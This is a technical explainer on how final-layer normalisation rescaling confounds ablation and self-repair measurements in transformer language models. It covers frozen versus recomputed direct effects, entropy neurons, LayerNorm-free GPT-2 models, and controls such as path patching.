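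They made the same calculation for one prominent neuron in each of three models, on both true and false statements and at two strengths of the swap. In six of these twelve cases, rescaling alone would have changed the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the change they measured. For example, a Gemma neuron initially lowered the margin by 0.72 on false statements. With an S/S′ of 1.08, rescaling should have lowered its contribution by a further 0.057, but the contribution rose by 1.33. In such cases, the rescaling makes the neuron's response look smaller than it is.

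In the six cases with the right direction, the share ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. At the ordinary full swap, it was at most 0.6%. All three neurons went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, and multiplying by a positive number cannot cause that change.

The share could be higher than 4.5% for other neurons, because it depends on how large a neuron's original contribution is compared with its response. If the Qwen neuron's contribution had changed by only 0.5, the same 0.315 would have been 63% of the change. Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons with strong responses, so a small share is expected. They did not do the calculation for Mistral, the fourth model in their study, and they warn that the result does not carry over to deletions.

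### The same change of scale as 59%, 9% or 1%

The 30%, 20% and 4.5% do not compete as estimates of one quantity:

| Study | Intervention | What the percentage describes | Normalisation involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda, about 30% | Resample ablation of one head | Rescaling of the whole logit, as a capped share of the head's direct effect | Final only |
| Gong and colleagues, about 20% | Ablation of three heads, then of each other head in turn | Growth in the backup heads' scores that disappears when the denominators are frozen | Every LayerNorm |
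| Ahmad and colleagues, at most 4.5% | Swap of one or two neurons, sometimes exaggerated | Rescaling of one later neuron's contribution, as a share of that neuron's response | Final only |

A single ablation can give very different percentages depending on whether the rescaling term is divided by the ablated head's direct effect or by the self-repair. In the example with a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a rescaling term of 0.294, suppose that the backup head contributed 0.1 before the ablation and 0.3 after it, both at the original scale. Self-repair is then 0.294 + 0.2 = 0.494, and the two percentages are close, at 59% of the direct effect and 60% of the self-repair.

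The backup head's contribution alone grows from 0.1 to 0.306 when we calculate the new value with the new scale. Ahmad and colleagues' formula attributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of this growth, or 1%, to rescaling. The calculation for the logit uses the same 2% fall in scale but applies it to a value of nearly 15 instead of 0.1.

The percentage also depends on whether one measures a single logit or the difference between two logits. If a rival token has a logit of 12.4 and neither head affects it, rescaling adds only about 0.046 to the gap between the two tokens, which is 9% of the direct effect, compared with 59% for the single logit. A large rescaling term for single logits is therefore compatible with backup heads explaining almost all the repair in the two-name task.

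A model with no final normalisation would remove the ambiguity, because it would have no S to change and all of its self-repair would have to come from later components. Baroni and colleagues have removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them, so one could ablate the same heads in an original model and its LayerNorm-free version. Less self-repair in the LayerNorm-free version would be evidence that normalisation contributes. The difference would not measure that contribution exactly, because fine-tuning may also change how the backup heads and erasing neurons behave, and the earlier LayerNorms would be missing too.

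## How far frozen direct effects differ from the effect of removing a component

Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen and recomputed direct effects of attention heads, which can differ only through the final scale. They did not use their LayerNorm-free models to measure self-repair.

### Every head in GPT-2 Small

They calculated both effects for all the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, on the logit of the correct next token. The texts were 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile. The filter drops sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the text they used for fine-tuning. They summarise the disagreement as a normalised mean absolute error (NMAE):

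NMAE = average of |frozen − recomputed| / average of |recomputed| × 100%

If two heads have recomputed effects of 0.2 and 1.0 and frozen effects of 0.5 and 1.2, the errors are 0.3 and 0.2. The NMAE is the mean error divided by the mean recomputed effect, 0.25/0.6, or 42%. A method that gave every head an effect of zero would score 100%, so an NMAE near 50% means that the average error of frozen direct effects is about half that method's.

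Baroni and colleagues compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions. One kept its LayerNorms through ordinary fine-tuning, and the other uses a fixed linear map in place of each LayerNorm.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | NMAE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

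The zero in the last row follows from the algebra. If a constant K takes the place of S, removing c lowers the logit by

(w·r)/K − (w·(r − c))/K = (w·c)/K

which is the frozen direct effect. The result is therefore not a discovery about GPT-2, but it is a useful check on the calculation. If Baroni and colleagues had mistakenly added the LayerNorm bias to each head's term, for example, the error would not have been zero.

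In the models that keep LayerNorm, the two-term formula gives the error for each head and token:

frozen − recomputed = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit − b − frozen)

This is also the rescaling term that Rushing and Nanda would measure for a last-layer head in a parallel model under zero ablation.

The two studies report the error as a percentage of different effects. If a frozen effect is too large by 49% of the recomputed effect, the error is 0.49/1.49, or 33%, of the frozen effect. That is close to Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30% of the direct effect, but it is weak evidence that the studies agree, because their figure comes from resample ablation, selected tokens and capped percentages.

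### What an average error of 49% supports

The 49% figure is good evidence that freezing the scale rather than recomputing it matters for heads in GPT-2 Small, but it is much less useful for correcting any particular attribution.

The NMAE uses absolute values, so it omits the sign of the error. If a head's frozen effect is 1 and the error is 49% of the recomputed effect, the recomputed effect could be 0.67 or 1.96. The formula suggests that frozen effects are usually too high, because both factors on its right-hand side are normally positive. Deleting a head tends to shorten the residual stream, and the correct token's logit is usually well above the vocabulary average.

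The NMAE also does not show whether the two methods rank heads differently. If three heads have frozen effects of 2, 1 and 0.5 and recomputed effects of 1.71, 0.71 and 0.21, the NMAE is 33% and both methods rank the heads in the same order. If the frozen effects are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and the recomputed effects are 0.55, 0.68 and 0.80, the NMAE is also 33%, but the order is reversed. This can happen if the first head writes a long vector in the direction of the residual stream and removing the third hardly changes S.

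Multiplying every frozen effect by a constant would not correct the error. Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportional relationship between the sizes of the error and the effect, so they divided one average by the other instead of averaging the ratios. One reason is that, in the formula, the error depends on the token's whole logit and the change in scale, and only slightly on the head's own contribution to that logit.

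They do not state what the 95% interval is taken over. In a post about the paper, Baroni and colleagues plot the NMAE for each head and describe the roughly 50% figure as an average across all heads. With about half a million tokens, chance variation between tokens should be small, so the wide interval probably reflects differences between heads.

The 49% figure could depend heavily on how errors were combined across heads. Suppose one head has an average effect of 1 with an error of 0.1, and another has an average effect of 0.01 with an error of 0.01. Their percentage errors are 10% and 100%, which average to 55%, but dividing the total error by the total effect gives 11%. If the 49% is an average of percentages, heads that barely affect the output count as much as the most important ones.

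They also do not state whether they centred the logits, which affects the error. In the earlier example, a token has an uncentred logit of −85, the vocabulary average is −100, and every b is zero. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to this token's logit without changing the average, and deleting the head gives S/S′ = 1.02. The uncentred logit falls by 2.21, so the frozen effect of 0.5 understates the fall by 1.71, or 77% of the recomputed effect. The centred logit falls by only 0.21, so the frozen effect overstates the fall by 0.29, or 138% of the recomputed effect.

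The 49% figure does not apply to the gap between two tokens' logits. If b is the same for both tokens and the head contributes 0.5 to a gap of 3, the same change of scale produces an error of 0.05, or about 11% of the recomputed effect on the gap.

The recomputed effect also deletes the head's output outright. Of the three standard ablations, deletion generally disturbs the scale most, so the gap may well be smaller for mean or resample replacement. This is an inference, because Baroni and colleagues tested only deletion. In the earlier example of a residual stream of length 100 and a head output of length 10, a logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5 give these errors:

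| What replaces the head's output | Error in the frozen effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Average output, of length 6 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated output, of length 10 | 0.22 |

The table's figures are for a replacement with no direct effect of its own. If the head's average output supplies 0.3 of its direct effect of 0.5, mean ablation removes only 0.2, and the error is about 0.28. The error can therefore be smaller in logits but larger as a percentage.

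Finally, the 49% figure covers only attention heads in one model with 124 million parameters, not MLP layers or neurons. It therefore applies more narrowly than the paper's claim that LayerNorm is dispensable, which the abstract of the 2026 version limits to GPT-2 models. That version also has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

### Misreadings of a frozen direct effect

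Suppose a head's output is 2% of the final residual stream, c = 0.02r. Deleting the head changes no logit, because r keeps its direction. But the head's frozen direct effect on each token is 2% of that token's scale-dependent logit, or 0.3 for a logit of 15. If b is zero, ranking tokens by this effect gives the model's own top predictions in the right order, which looks like convincing evidence that the head helps to make the prediction. Real heads are rarely so well aligned with the stream, but any part of their output that lies along r contributes to their frozen direct effects in the same way.

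Frozen effects can also overstate how much a logit will fall on removal, and the difference can be large for groups of heads. For example, if ten heads each contribute 0.5 to a logit of 15, their frozen effects sum to a predicted drop of 5. But if each head's output has length 10 and a cosine of 0.25 with a stream of length 100, and the ten outputs are perpendicular to one another, removing them together shortens the stream to about 77.5. LayerNorm then scales the remaining 10 logit points up to 12.9, so the logit falls by only 2.1. This matters when testing a proposed circuit by deleting every head outside it, since the removed heads may supply much of the stream's length.

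If removing a head lowers the logit by only two thirds of the head's frozen direct effect, later components did not necessarily make up the missing third. Assuming that they did is the misreading most relevant to self-repair. A gap of this size is ordinary in Baroni and colleagues' calculation, where no other component changes its output.

A frozen direct effect near zero invites the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that the component does nothing to the output.

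### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

Entropy neurons are the clearest case. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually large output weights but almost no effect on individual logits. Stolfo and colleagues thought these weights had to be useful, because weight decay would otherwise have shrunk them during training.

To find such neurons in GPT-2 Small, they looked for long output vectors whose effects vary little across the vocabulary. They measured this variation by taking the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding vector, then computing the variance of the results. A low variance means the neuron moves all logits by nearly the same amount, which has little effect on the softmax output.

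Stolfo and colleagues then used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to rank directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. GPT-2 Small has 768 of these directions, and the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. In the remaining dozen or so directions, even a long vector barely changes any logit. They call these directions an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively into it.

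Before making the comparison, Stolfo and colleagues removed the all-ones direction from the neurons' output weights, because LayerNorm's centring discards anything written along it.

Writing into the other null-space directions changes the model's confidence. For example, if the other components add up to a vector of length 100 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 50, the stream's length becomes √12,500, or about 111.8. S therefore grows by 11.8%, which divides the logits by 1.118 (taking b as zero). If only two tokens have non-negligible probability and their logits were 4 apart, the gap shrinks to 3.58 and the more likely token's probability falls from 98.2% to 97.3%.

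This seemingly small change has a large effect on the loss when the favourite is wrong. Language models are trained to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. The neuron raises the loss by about 0.01 if the favourite is correct, but lowers it by 0.41 if the other token is correct.

Direct logit attribution gives this neuron a score of zero for both tokens. But deleting the neuron would raise a logit of 15 to 16.8, so its recomputed direct effect on that token is −1.8. In this extreme case, the error is as large as the effect itself, so the NMAE is 100%.

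### The same ablation with LayerNorm free and frozen

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average value and compared the change in the loss with the scale recomputed and with the scale frozen:

total = average of |loss before − loss after, with S′|

frozen = average of |loss before − loss after, with S|

The experiment used 25,600 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text. The two measurements differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but not for the 100 random ones, and in some cases freezing the denominator left only a small fraction of an entropy neuron's effect.

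This is a stronger test than looking for neurons that change S a lot. A neuron that strongly promotes one token may write a long vector too, and would then have both a large direct effect and a large effect through the scale. To single out neurons that work mainly through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues use the ratio

share through the scale = 1 − frozen/total

The share was around 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% for those of Gemma 2B and the Pythia models tested.

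These shares do not split the effect into two parts that add up, because both measurements average absolute values. If the loss on some token changes by +0.3 with the scale frozen, and the change of scale contributes −0.2, the total is +0.1 and the formula gives −200%. The shares are more reliable for separating groups of neurons than for measuring precisely how much of one neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm.

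The directions of the neurons' output vectors support the same conclusion. For each last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues measured the fraction of the output vector's length that lies in the bottom 12 directions of the unembedding. For a randomly oriented vector, this fraction would be about 12.5%, the square root of 12/768. The neurons with the highest fractions also had the largest share of their effect acting through the LayerNorm scale. Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2 7B, using the bottom 40 directions.

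Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helps create these directions. Two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in dropout support this. The version with dropout has lower singular values, most clearly among the ten or so smallest. They did not test whether this explains the weaker entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma.

The same study also describes token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence by changing the logits directly rather than through the scale. They change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. The frozen direct effect on a single token would include such a neuron's contribution, but recognising the pattern would require looking across the vocabulary.

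### Entropy neurons after the removal of LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through S, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. They ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer by the length of their output weights divided by the variance of their effect across the vocabulary. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 were the top three in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the LayerNorm-free version.

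They then set each neuron to its average activation on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, all three ablations changed the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. In the LayerNorm-free model, the effect disappeared.

Ablating all three neurons together in the original model reduced the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The neurons had therefore been making the model less confident. In the LayerNorm-free model, ablating them did not measurably change either entropy or loss.

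Unlike the 0% attribution error, this result does not follow from the algebra alone. With a constant scale, the neurons can no longer affect the logits by changing the scale, but fine-tuning could have let them affect the logits directly, by turning their output away from the null space or by changing the unembedding. Baroni and colleagues found that the null space became slightly smaller in both fine-tuned versions and that the neurons still wrote mostly into it.

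The fine-tuned control kept its LayerNorms, but its entropy neurons had much less effect than the original model's. Baroni and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning settings but have no good explanation. Fine-tuning may therefore explain part of the drop from the original to the LayerNorm-free model. The effect that remained in the control and vanished in the LayerNorm-free model is better evidence for the role of S than the full drop.

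The LayerNorm-free models are also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 after LayerNorm was removed. Disabled entropy neurons are an obvious possible explanation, but not the only one. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control lowered its entropy to that of the LayerNorm-free model, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

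The effect also varies with model size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family, Baroni and colleagues found that the top three neurons had about a tenth of the effect they had in GPT-2 Small, and in the opposite direction. According to their post, these neurons make GPT-2 XL more confident. An appendix to the paper also reports a reversal but words its direction differently. A neuron could raise confidence by cancelling what other components have written into the null space, which would shorten the stream, but Baroni and colleagues did not test whether this happens in GPT-2 XL.

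### When an entropy neuron responds to an ablation

Entropy neurons also complicate the measurement of self-repair, because earlier heads can control them. Stolfo and colleagues studied this on repeated text, where attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of a token and predict the token that followed it. When they gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text twice in a row, its predictions became much more confident on the second copy.

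Neuron 2378 in the last layer limits the model's confidence when a sequence repeats. When its activation on the second copy was kept from rising above its average on the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by as much as 70%. On natural text with a repeated run of six tokens, it fell by up to 20%.

They then disabled induction heads by making them attend only to the first token, where inactive heads often attend. Disabling head L5H1 considerably lowered the neuron's average activation. Disabling L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but disabling all three heads brought the activation close to its level on unrepeated text.

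Ablating an induction head can shrink the final scale both by removing the head's own vector and by reducing an entropy neuron's output. Suppose the neuron's output in the earlier example falls from length 50 to 20. The stream then shortens from 111.8 to 102.0, so S/S′ is 1.096. This change alone would raise a scale-dependent logit of 10 by 0.96.

Rushing and Nanda's subtraction would assign the whole 0.96 to LayerNorm, because the neuron's frozen direct effect is close to zero before and after the ablation and so adds almost nothing to the sum of the later components' responses. The arithmetic is correct, since the logit rose only because S fell, but S fell because a later component changed its output. For heads with entropy neurons downstream, the rescaling term can therefore include later components' responses to the ablation. Stolfo and colleagues did not measure self-repair, so the size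 of this contribution is unknown.

This problem affects last-layer heads in GPT-2 but not in Pythia, because in GPT-2 the entropy neurons in the last MLP layer come after them. Rushing and Nanda's more direct test holds every later component at its original value during the ablation. This keeps the entropy neurons fixed, so the only change of scale comes from the head's own vector.

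## Ways to control for the rescaling in an ablation experiment

The final normalisation comes after every component, so only the logits depend on its scale within the same forward pass. This makes the scale easy to control. The other normalisations are harder to control because later components use their output.

### Freezing only the final scale

An ordinary ablation run already provides the modified residual stream r′ and its scale S′. To freeze the final scale, one divides r′ by the original S instead:

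frozen logit = (w·r′)/S + b = (S′/S)·(ablated logit − b) + b

This takes one multiplication per token and doesn't require running the model again. In the earlier example, the original logit is 15, the ablated head has a direct effect of 0.5, a backup head adds 0.2, and S/S′ is 1.02. The ablated logit is 14.994, so the head seems to have almost no effect. With the scale frozen, the logit is 14.7. The drop of 0.3 is the 0.5 lost by ablating the head minus the 0.2 added by the backup head.

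Freezing the final scale isolates what the components write in the token's unembedding direction. It does not undo the ablation's effects on earlier normalisations, which may have altered what later components wrote. It also hides any response by entropy neurons, since these neurons affect the output almost entirely through that scale.

If b is zero, measuring accuracy doesn't require this control, because the frozen and ablated logits put the tokens in the same order. The loss and the probabilities do depend on the scale, so controlling for it requires calculating every token's frozen logit before applying the softmax.

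### Splitting a total effect into three parts

The same two runs are enough to split the total effect into the removed direct effect, the changes in later components and the rescaling term. For one token at one position, the steps are:

1. Run the unmodified model. Store every component's output, the last residual stream r, the scale S and the centred logit. Fold the final normalisation's gain, bias and centring into w and b.
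2. Run the model again with the replacement c′ in place of the component's output c. Let everything downstream respond, including all the scales, and store the same quantities.
3. Calculate the removed direct effect, w·(c′ − c)/S.
4. For each later component, subtract its old output from its new one, take the dot product with w and divide by S. The sum of the results is R, the contribution of the changed later components.
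5. Calculate the rescaling term, (w·r′)(1/S′ − 1/S).
6. Add the three results and compare the sum with the change in the logit. They should agree up to rounding error.

In the example, the three parts are −0.5, +0.2 and +0.294, which add up to −0.006.

Step 5 calculates the rescaling term separately so that errors show up in step 6. Rushing and Nanda instead obtain the LayerNorm part by subtracting everything else from the measured self-repair, which would hide a forgotten component or an arithmetic mistake in that part. Likely mistakes are dividing by S′ in step 4 or counting both an MLP layer and its neurons. Gemma 2 models compress large logits after the unembedding, so for them the split applies to the logits before compression.

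An experiment over many tokens should split each token's effect into its three parts, then average each part across tokens. The three averages add up to the average total effect. This avoids the capped percentages that made the 30% figure hard to interpret.

The rescaling term can be split once more, to separate the effect of the ablated component's own vector from that of later components on the length of the stream. Let S″ be the scale of r + c′ − c, the residual stream in which only the ablated component has changed. Then

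rescaling from the component alone = w·(r + c′ − c)·(1/S″ − 1/S)

Suppose S/S″ is 1.012 in the example. The component alone then accounts for 0.012 × 14.5 = 0.174 of the rescaling term, and the responses of later components account for the other 0.12. An entropy neuron's response would be included in that 0.12. The calculation uses only stored vectors.

### Freezing every scale in the model

GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. To freeze them all, a researcher stores each one's scale at every position in the unmodified run and reuses these scales in the ablation run. Gong and colleagues did this to check that rescaling had not created the backup heads they found.

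This control stops an ablation from changing the LayerNorm scales applied to later components' inputs, as well as the final scale. It needs a new run because those components now compute different outputs. It also gives them inputs outside their normal range. If an ablation shortens the residual stream by 10%, an MLP layer normally still receives a vector of its usual length. With the scale frozen, the vector is 10% shorter, and the layer's neurons may respond in ways they never would in the real model.

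An experiment in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to predict the result of freezing an earlier scale. The models combine full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. The experiment sets four of the most strongly activated entries to zero at the input of every full-attention layer, then normalises with either the denominator from just before the deletion or the smaller one that results from it.

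In a model with 340 million parameters, the deletion cut the average score on four tasks from 28.91% to 4.49%. With the denominators frozen, the score was 15.23%, so rescaling had caused a large part of the damage. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the score after deletion was 28.91% with ordinary normalisation and 22.27% with frozen denominators, so rescaling had reduced the damage. These percentages do not apply to ablating a head, because the experiment deleted entries from a layer's input and later normalisations could still change in response. But they are a good reason not to assume that rescaling always repairs damage.

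One can freeze the final scale independently of the earlier ones, and two ablation runs cover all four combinations. One run leaves the earlier scales free and the other freezes them. For each run, one can calculate the logit with either the original final scale or a recomputed one. Comparing the two runs at the same final scale gives the effect of the earlier normalisations, which the three-way split includes in R.

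### Replacing the output instead of deleting it

Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream the most. Mean and resample ablation usually reduce the change in scale but do not prevent it.

The choice between mean and zero ablation also changes what the experiment measures. If a head writes the same useful vector on every text, mean ablation leaves its contribution intact, while zero ablation removes it. Measuring less self-repair under mean ablation could therefore reflect a smaller rescaling, a smaller loss of signal, or both.

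Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for a replacement's dose, which is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. Let a be a neuron's activation on a prompt, a* its activation on the matching prompt with the opposite answer, m the midpoint between them, and v the replacement value. Then

dose = 2(m − v)/(a* − a)

Suppose the activations are 3 and 1 for one pair of prompts, and 2.2 and 1.8 for another. The midpoint is 2 in both pairs. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 in the first pair and −10 in the second, so it reverses and amplifies the signal instead of removing it. If the average activation over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives doses of 0.5 and 2.5. In the second pair, it makes the original signal two and a half times as strong.

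Setting the neuron to the midpoint, which Ahmad and colleagues use as their neutral intervention, gives a dose of zero in both pairs. This method requires matched prompts with opposite answers, which ordinary text does not provide. A better replacement makes the intervention easier to interpret, but S′ can differ from S, so one still has to measure the scale.

### Path patching

Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which changes a component's output along only one route to another component. To test the route from head A to a later head B, a researcher recomputes B's output after replacing A's output in the residual stream that B reads. All other components keep their original inputs, except any that the researcher allows to respond to B. The effect on the logit measures how much of A's influence passes through B.

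This excludes backup heads that are not on the chosen route, but the researcher still has to choose whether to keep the final scale S or recalculate it. For the direct route from a head to the logits, the modified residual stream is r + c′ − c. Keeping S gives the change in the head's frozen direct effect, which is −0.5 in the earlier example of a last-layer head, while recalculating the scale gives −0.21. Code that edits the last residual stream and then applies the final LayerNorm recalculates the scale, so a researcher may do this without having considered the choice.

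Longer routes involve the same choice at each receiving component, because each one has its own input normalisation. Two path-patching results are therefore comparable only if the researchers made the same choices in both experiments, for the final scale and for the intermediate ones. The method also takes more work than a single ablation, because the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of components.

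### Reporting the result with both scales

The frozen logit takes almost no extra compute, so a researcher can report the change in the logit with both scales, along with S/S′. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

For example, *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) uses short texts that state two facts, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and then ask about one of them. Shu found a direction in the middle-layer activations that represents whether the two attributes match, then measured how a very small edit along this direction changes the model's preference for the right attribute over the wrong one. The gain is the size of this change per unit of the edit.

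The average gain was positive in Qwen2.5-1.5B and negative in Llama-3.2-1B. Shu repeated the calculation with the final RMSNorm's denominator frozen in each condition. The values below are in thousandths, with 95% intervals over 64 groups of prompts.

| Model | Scale recomputed | Scale frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.193 (3.119 to 7.281) | +6.065 (3.948 to 8.246) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.425 (−8.930 to −5.902) | −7.655 (−9.138 to −6.141) |

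Both signs stay the same when the final scale is frozen, so the scale does not explain why the two models differ. Freezing it makes the gain about 17% larger in Qwen and 3% larger in Llama. This check is fairly easy to pass because Shu measures a difference between two logits, which a change of scale affects less than it affects a single logit, and because the edits are infinitesimal, whereas an ablation can change the scale substantially. Shu did not run this check on GPT-2 Small, the third model in the study.

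Ahmad and colleagues compare two runs of the same altered model, which gives much of the benefit of freezing the scale. The final LayerNorm scales of the two runs differed by less than 1% in all three models they checked.

A paper can also present attribution and ablation together without assuming they must agree. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by attribution, then tests them by replacing their outputs with zeros or with average outputs from the opposite condition. It does not present the attributions as a breakdown of the ablation effects, because final normalisation and later interactions can be nonlinear.

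### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

A more drastic control is to use a model whose scales cannot change. Baroni and colleagues made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2, extending work that co-author Stefan Heimersheim presented in 2024.

Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale in each LayerNorm with its average over a batch of tokens, frozen at the moment of replacement. They kept the centring, gain and bias, so each LayerNorm became a fixed linear map plus a constant. Replacing them all at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned in between. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, then replaced those on the inputs to attention, and finally the last LayerNorm. They also added a term to the training loss to encourage a similar scale at every position in the last residual stream.

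Removing the LayerNorms took between 300 fine-tuning steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control version of each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place. The table shows the losses on the filtered Pile.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed | Increase over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
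| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

The LayerNorm-free models have a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the originals, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 2% to 9% lower. Part of the increase in loss comes from fine-tuning on a different dataset, since the controls also do worse than the originals. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between the LayerNorm-free models and the controls.

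The small average penalty leaves out some severe failures. On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130, but its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences that their filter would have excluded.

### What changes inside a LayerNorm-free model

The overconfidence of the LayerNorm-free models also shows in their calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, it rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. The paper prints the original value as 0.0019, but with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

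The LayerNorm-free model also differs at the first token. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first position grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, while other positions stay much shorter. In the LayerNorm-free version, the first position stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. This is a plausible adaptation to a fixed scale, which cannot shrink an unusually long vector to the normal size. The extra loss term also encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues saw it in experiments without that term too.

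Attention changes less. Many heads in GPT-2 send much of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The share of heads that send at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%.

These changes make it harder to compare self-repair in the two models, because a difference could also come from heads attending to different positions or from inputs of different lengths. The fine-tuned control helps separate the effects of removing LayerNorm from those of fine-tuning, but it does not separate the effect of losing the rescaling from the effect of the model adapting to that loss.

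### Attribution patching does not improve

Researchers had expected that removing LayerNorm would make attribution patching's gradient estimates more accurate, because the gradient through a LayerNorm is zero along the direction of the residual stream.

Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts from a task that requires choosing between two names. They replaced the whole residual stream before each block and compared the true effect on the difference between the names' logits with the gradient estimate of that effect. They then summed the absolute errors over all token positions for each layer, in both the LayerNorm-free model and the fine-tuned control.

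The error did not fall without LayerNorm. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, meaning slightly larger errors, but this is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities, such as those in attention and the MLP layers, probably limit the method.

This is also evidence about freezing denominators in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues thought freezing might be useful when whole residual streams are replaced. Baroni and colleagues replaced whole residual streams, and even removing the changing denominators brought no gain. But they tested one task on one small model, and they measured a difference between two logits, which the final scale affects relatively little. Their result does not show that the final scale is unimportant for a single logit.

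### Whether the findings carry over

Baroni and colleagues say their LayerNorm-free models are internally similar to the originals but advise caution in using one as a proxy for the other. For example, patching gives nearly the same results in every layer, and the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium are the same in both versions, although these neurons no longer affect the LayerNorm-free model's output.

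*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic tasks, with and without RMSNorm. The qualitative patterns were the same in both, but the quantitative differences between architectures were smaller with RMSNorm. This suggests that a qualitative finding, such as which type of layer contributes most, may carry over better than a percentage, such as the amount of self-repair. A researcher could use a LayerNorm-free model to find a candidate backup head, then test that head in the original model with the final scale frozen.

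Newer methods remove normalisation during the original training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a gate that gradually moves each normalisation layer from its usual division to multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to match the normalised activations as closely as possible at the end of a warm-up period. If people use the resulting model, ablation results from it apply directly. It remains an open question whether those results carry over to a model that people already use with its normalisation in place.

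### By-product or part of the computation

Rushing and Nanda regard the rescaling as a by-product of ablation. They point out that an ablation can produce internal activations that no input would produce and that the model was never trained to handle. On this view, the rescaling obscures what the experiment is meant to find, so researchers should freeze the scale to remove it or use a milder ablation to reduce it.

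One can object to keeping the original S because the real model does rescale. The final normalisation is part of the trained model, and entropy neurons use it on ordinary text. If someone deletes a head and deploys the model, its outputs will include the effect of S′. The model never produces the logits computed with the original S. Baroni and colleagues' recomputed direct effect fits this view.

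The two sides agree on the arithmetic and differ over which quantity an ablation ought to measure. Each control answers a different question:

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| None: every scale recomputed | What does the model output after the ablation? |
| Final scale frozen | How much less do all the components together write towards the token? |
| Later components fixed, final scale recomputed | How much would the logit change if no later component responded? |
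| Every scale frozen | What would later components write if no normalisation responded? |
| Mean or resample ablation | How much depends on what the component wrote on this particular text? |
| Path patching | How much of the effect passes along one route, given a choice of scales? |
| LayerNorm removed by fine-tuning | How much self-repair occurs in a similar model that cannot rescale? |

The model never performs the frozen computation, but this is a much stronger objection to freezing every scale than to freezing only the last one. Freezing every scale gives later components inputs that they would not receive in the real model, so their responses may be artificial. If only the final scale is frozen, every component behaves exactly as it does in the ordinary ablation run, and the researcher just adds up the components' outputs using the final scale from the original run.

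The rescaling therefore changes the output, but it is not evidence that another component has compensated. The result with the scale recomputed is the one to use when deciding whether to delete a head from a working model, while a claim that a backup head took over needs the result with the scale frozen and the change in that head's own output. The difference may often not matter for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only has to decide whether a component is important, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. However, a change of scale could decide whether the search includes a component near the threshold.
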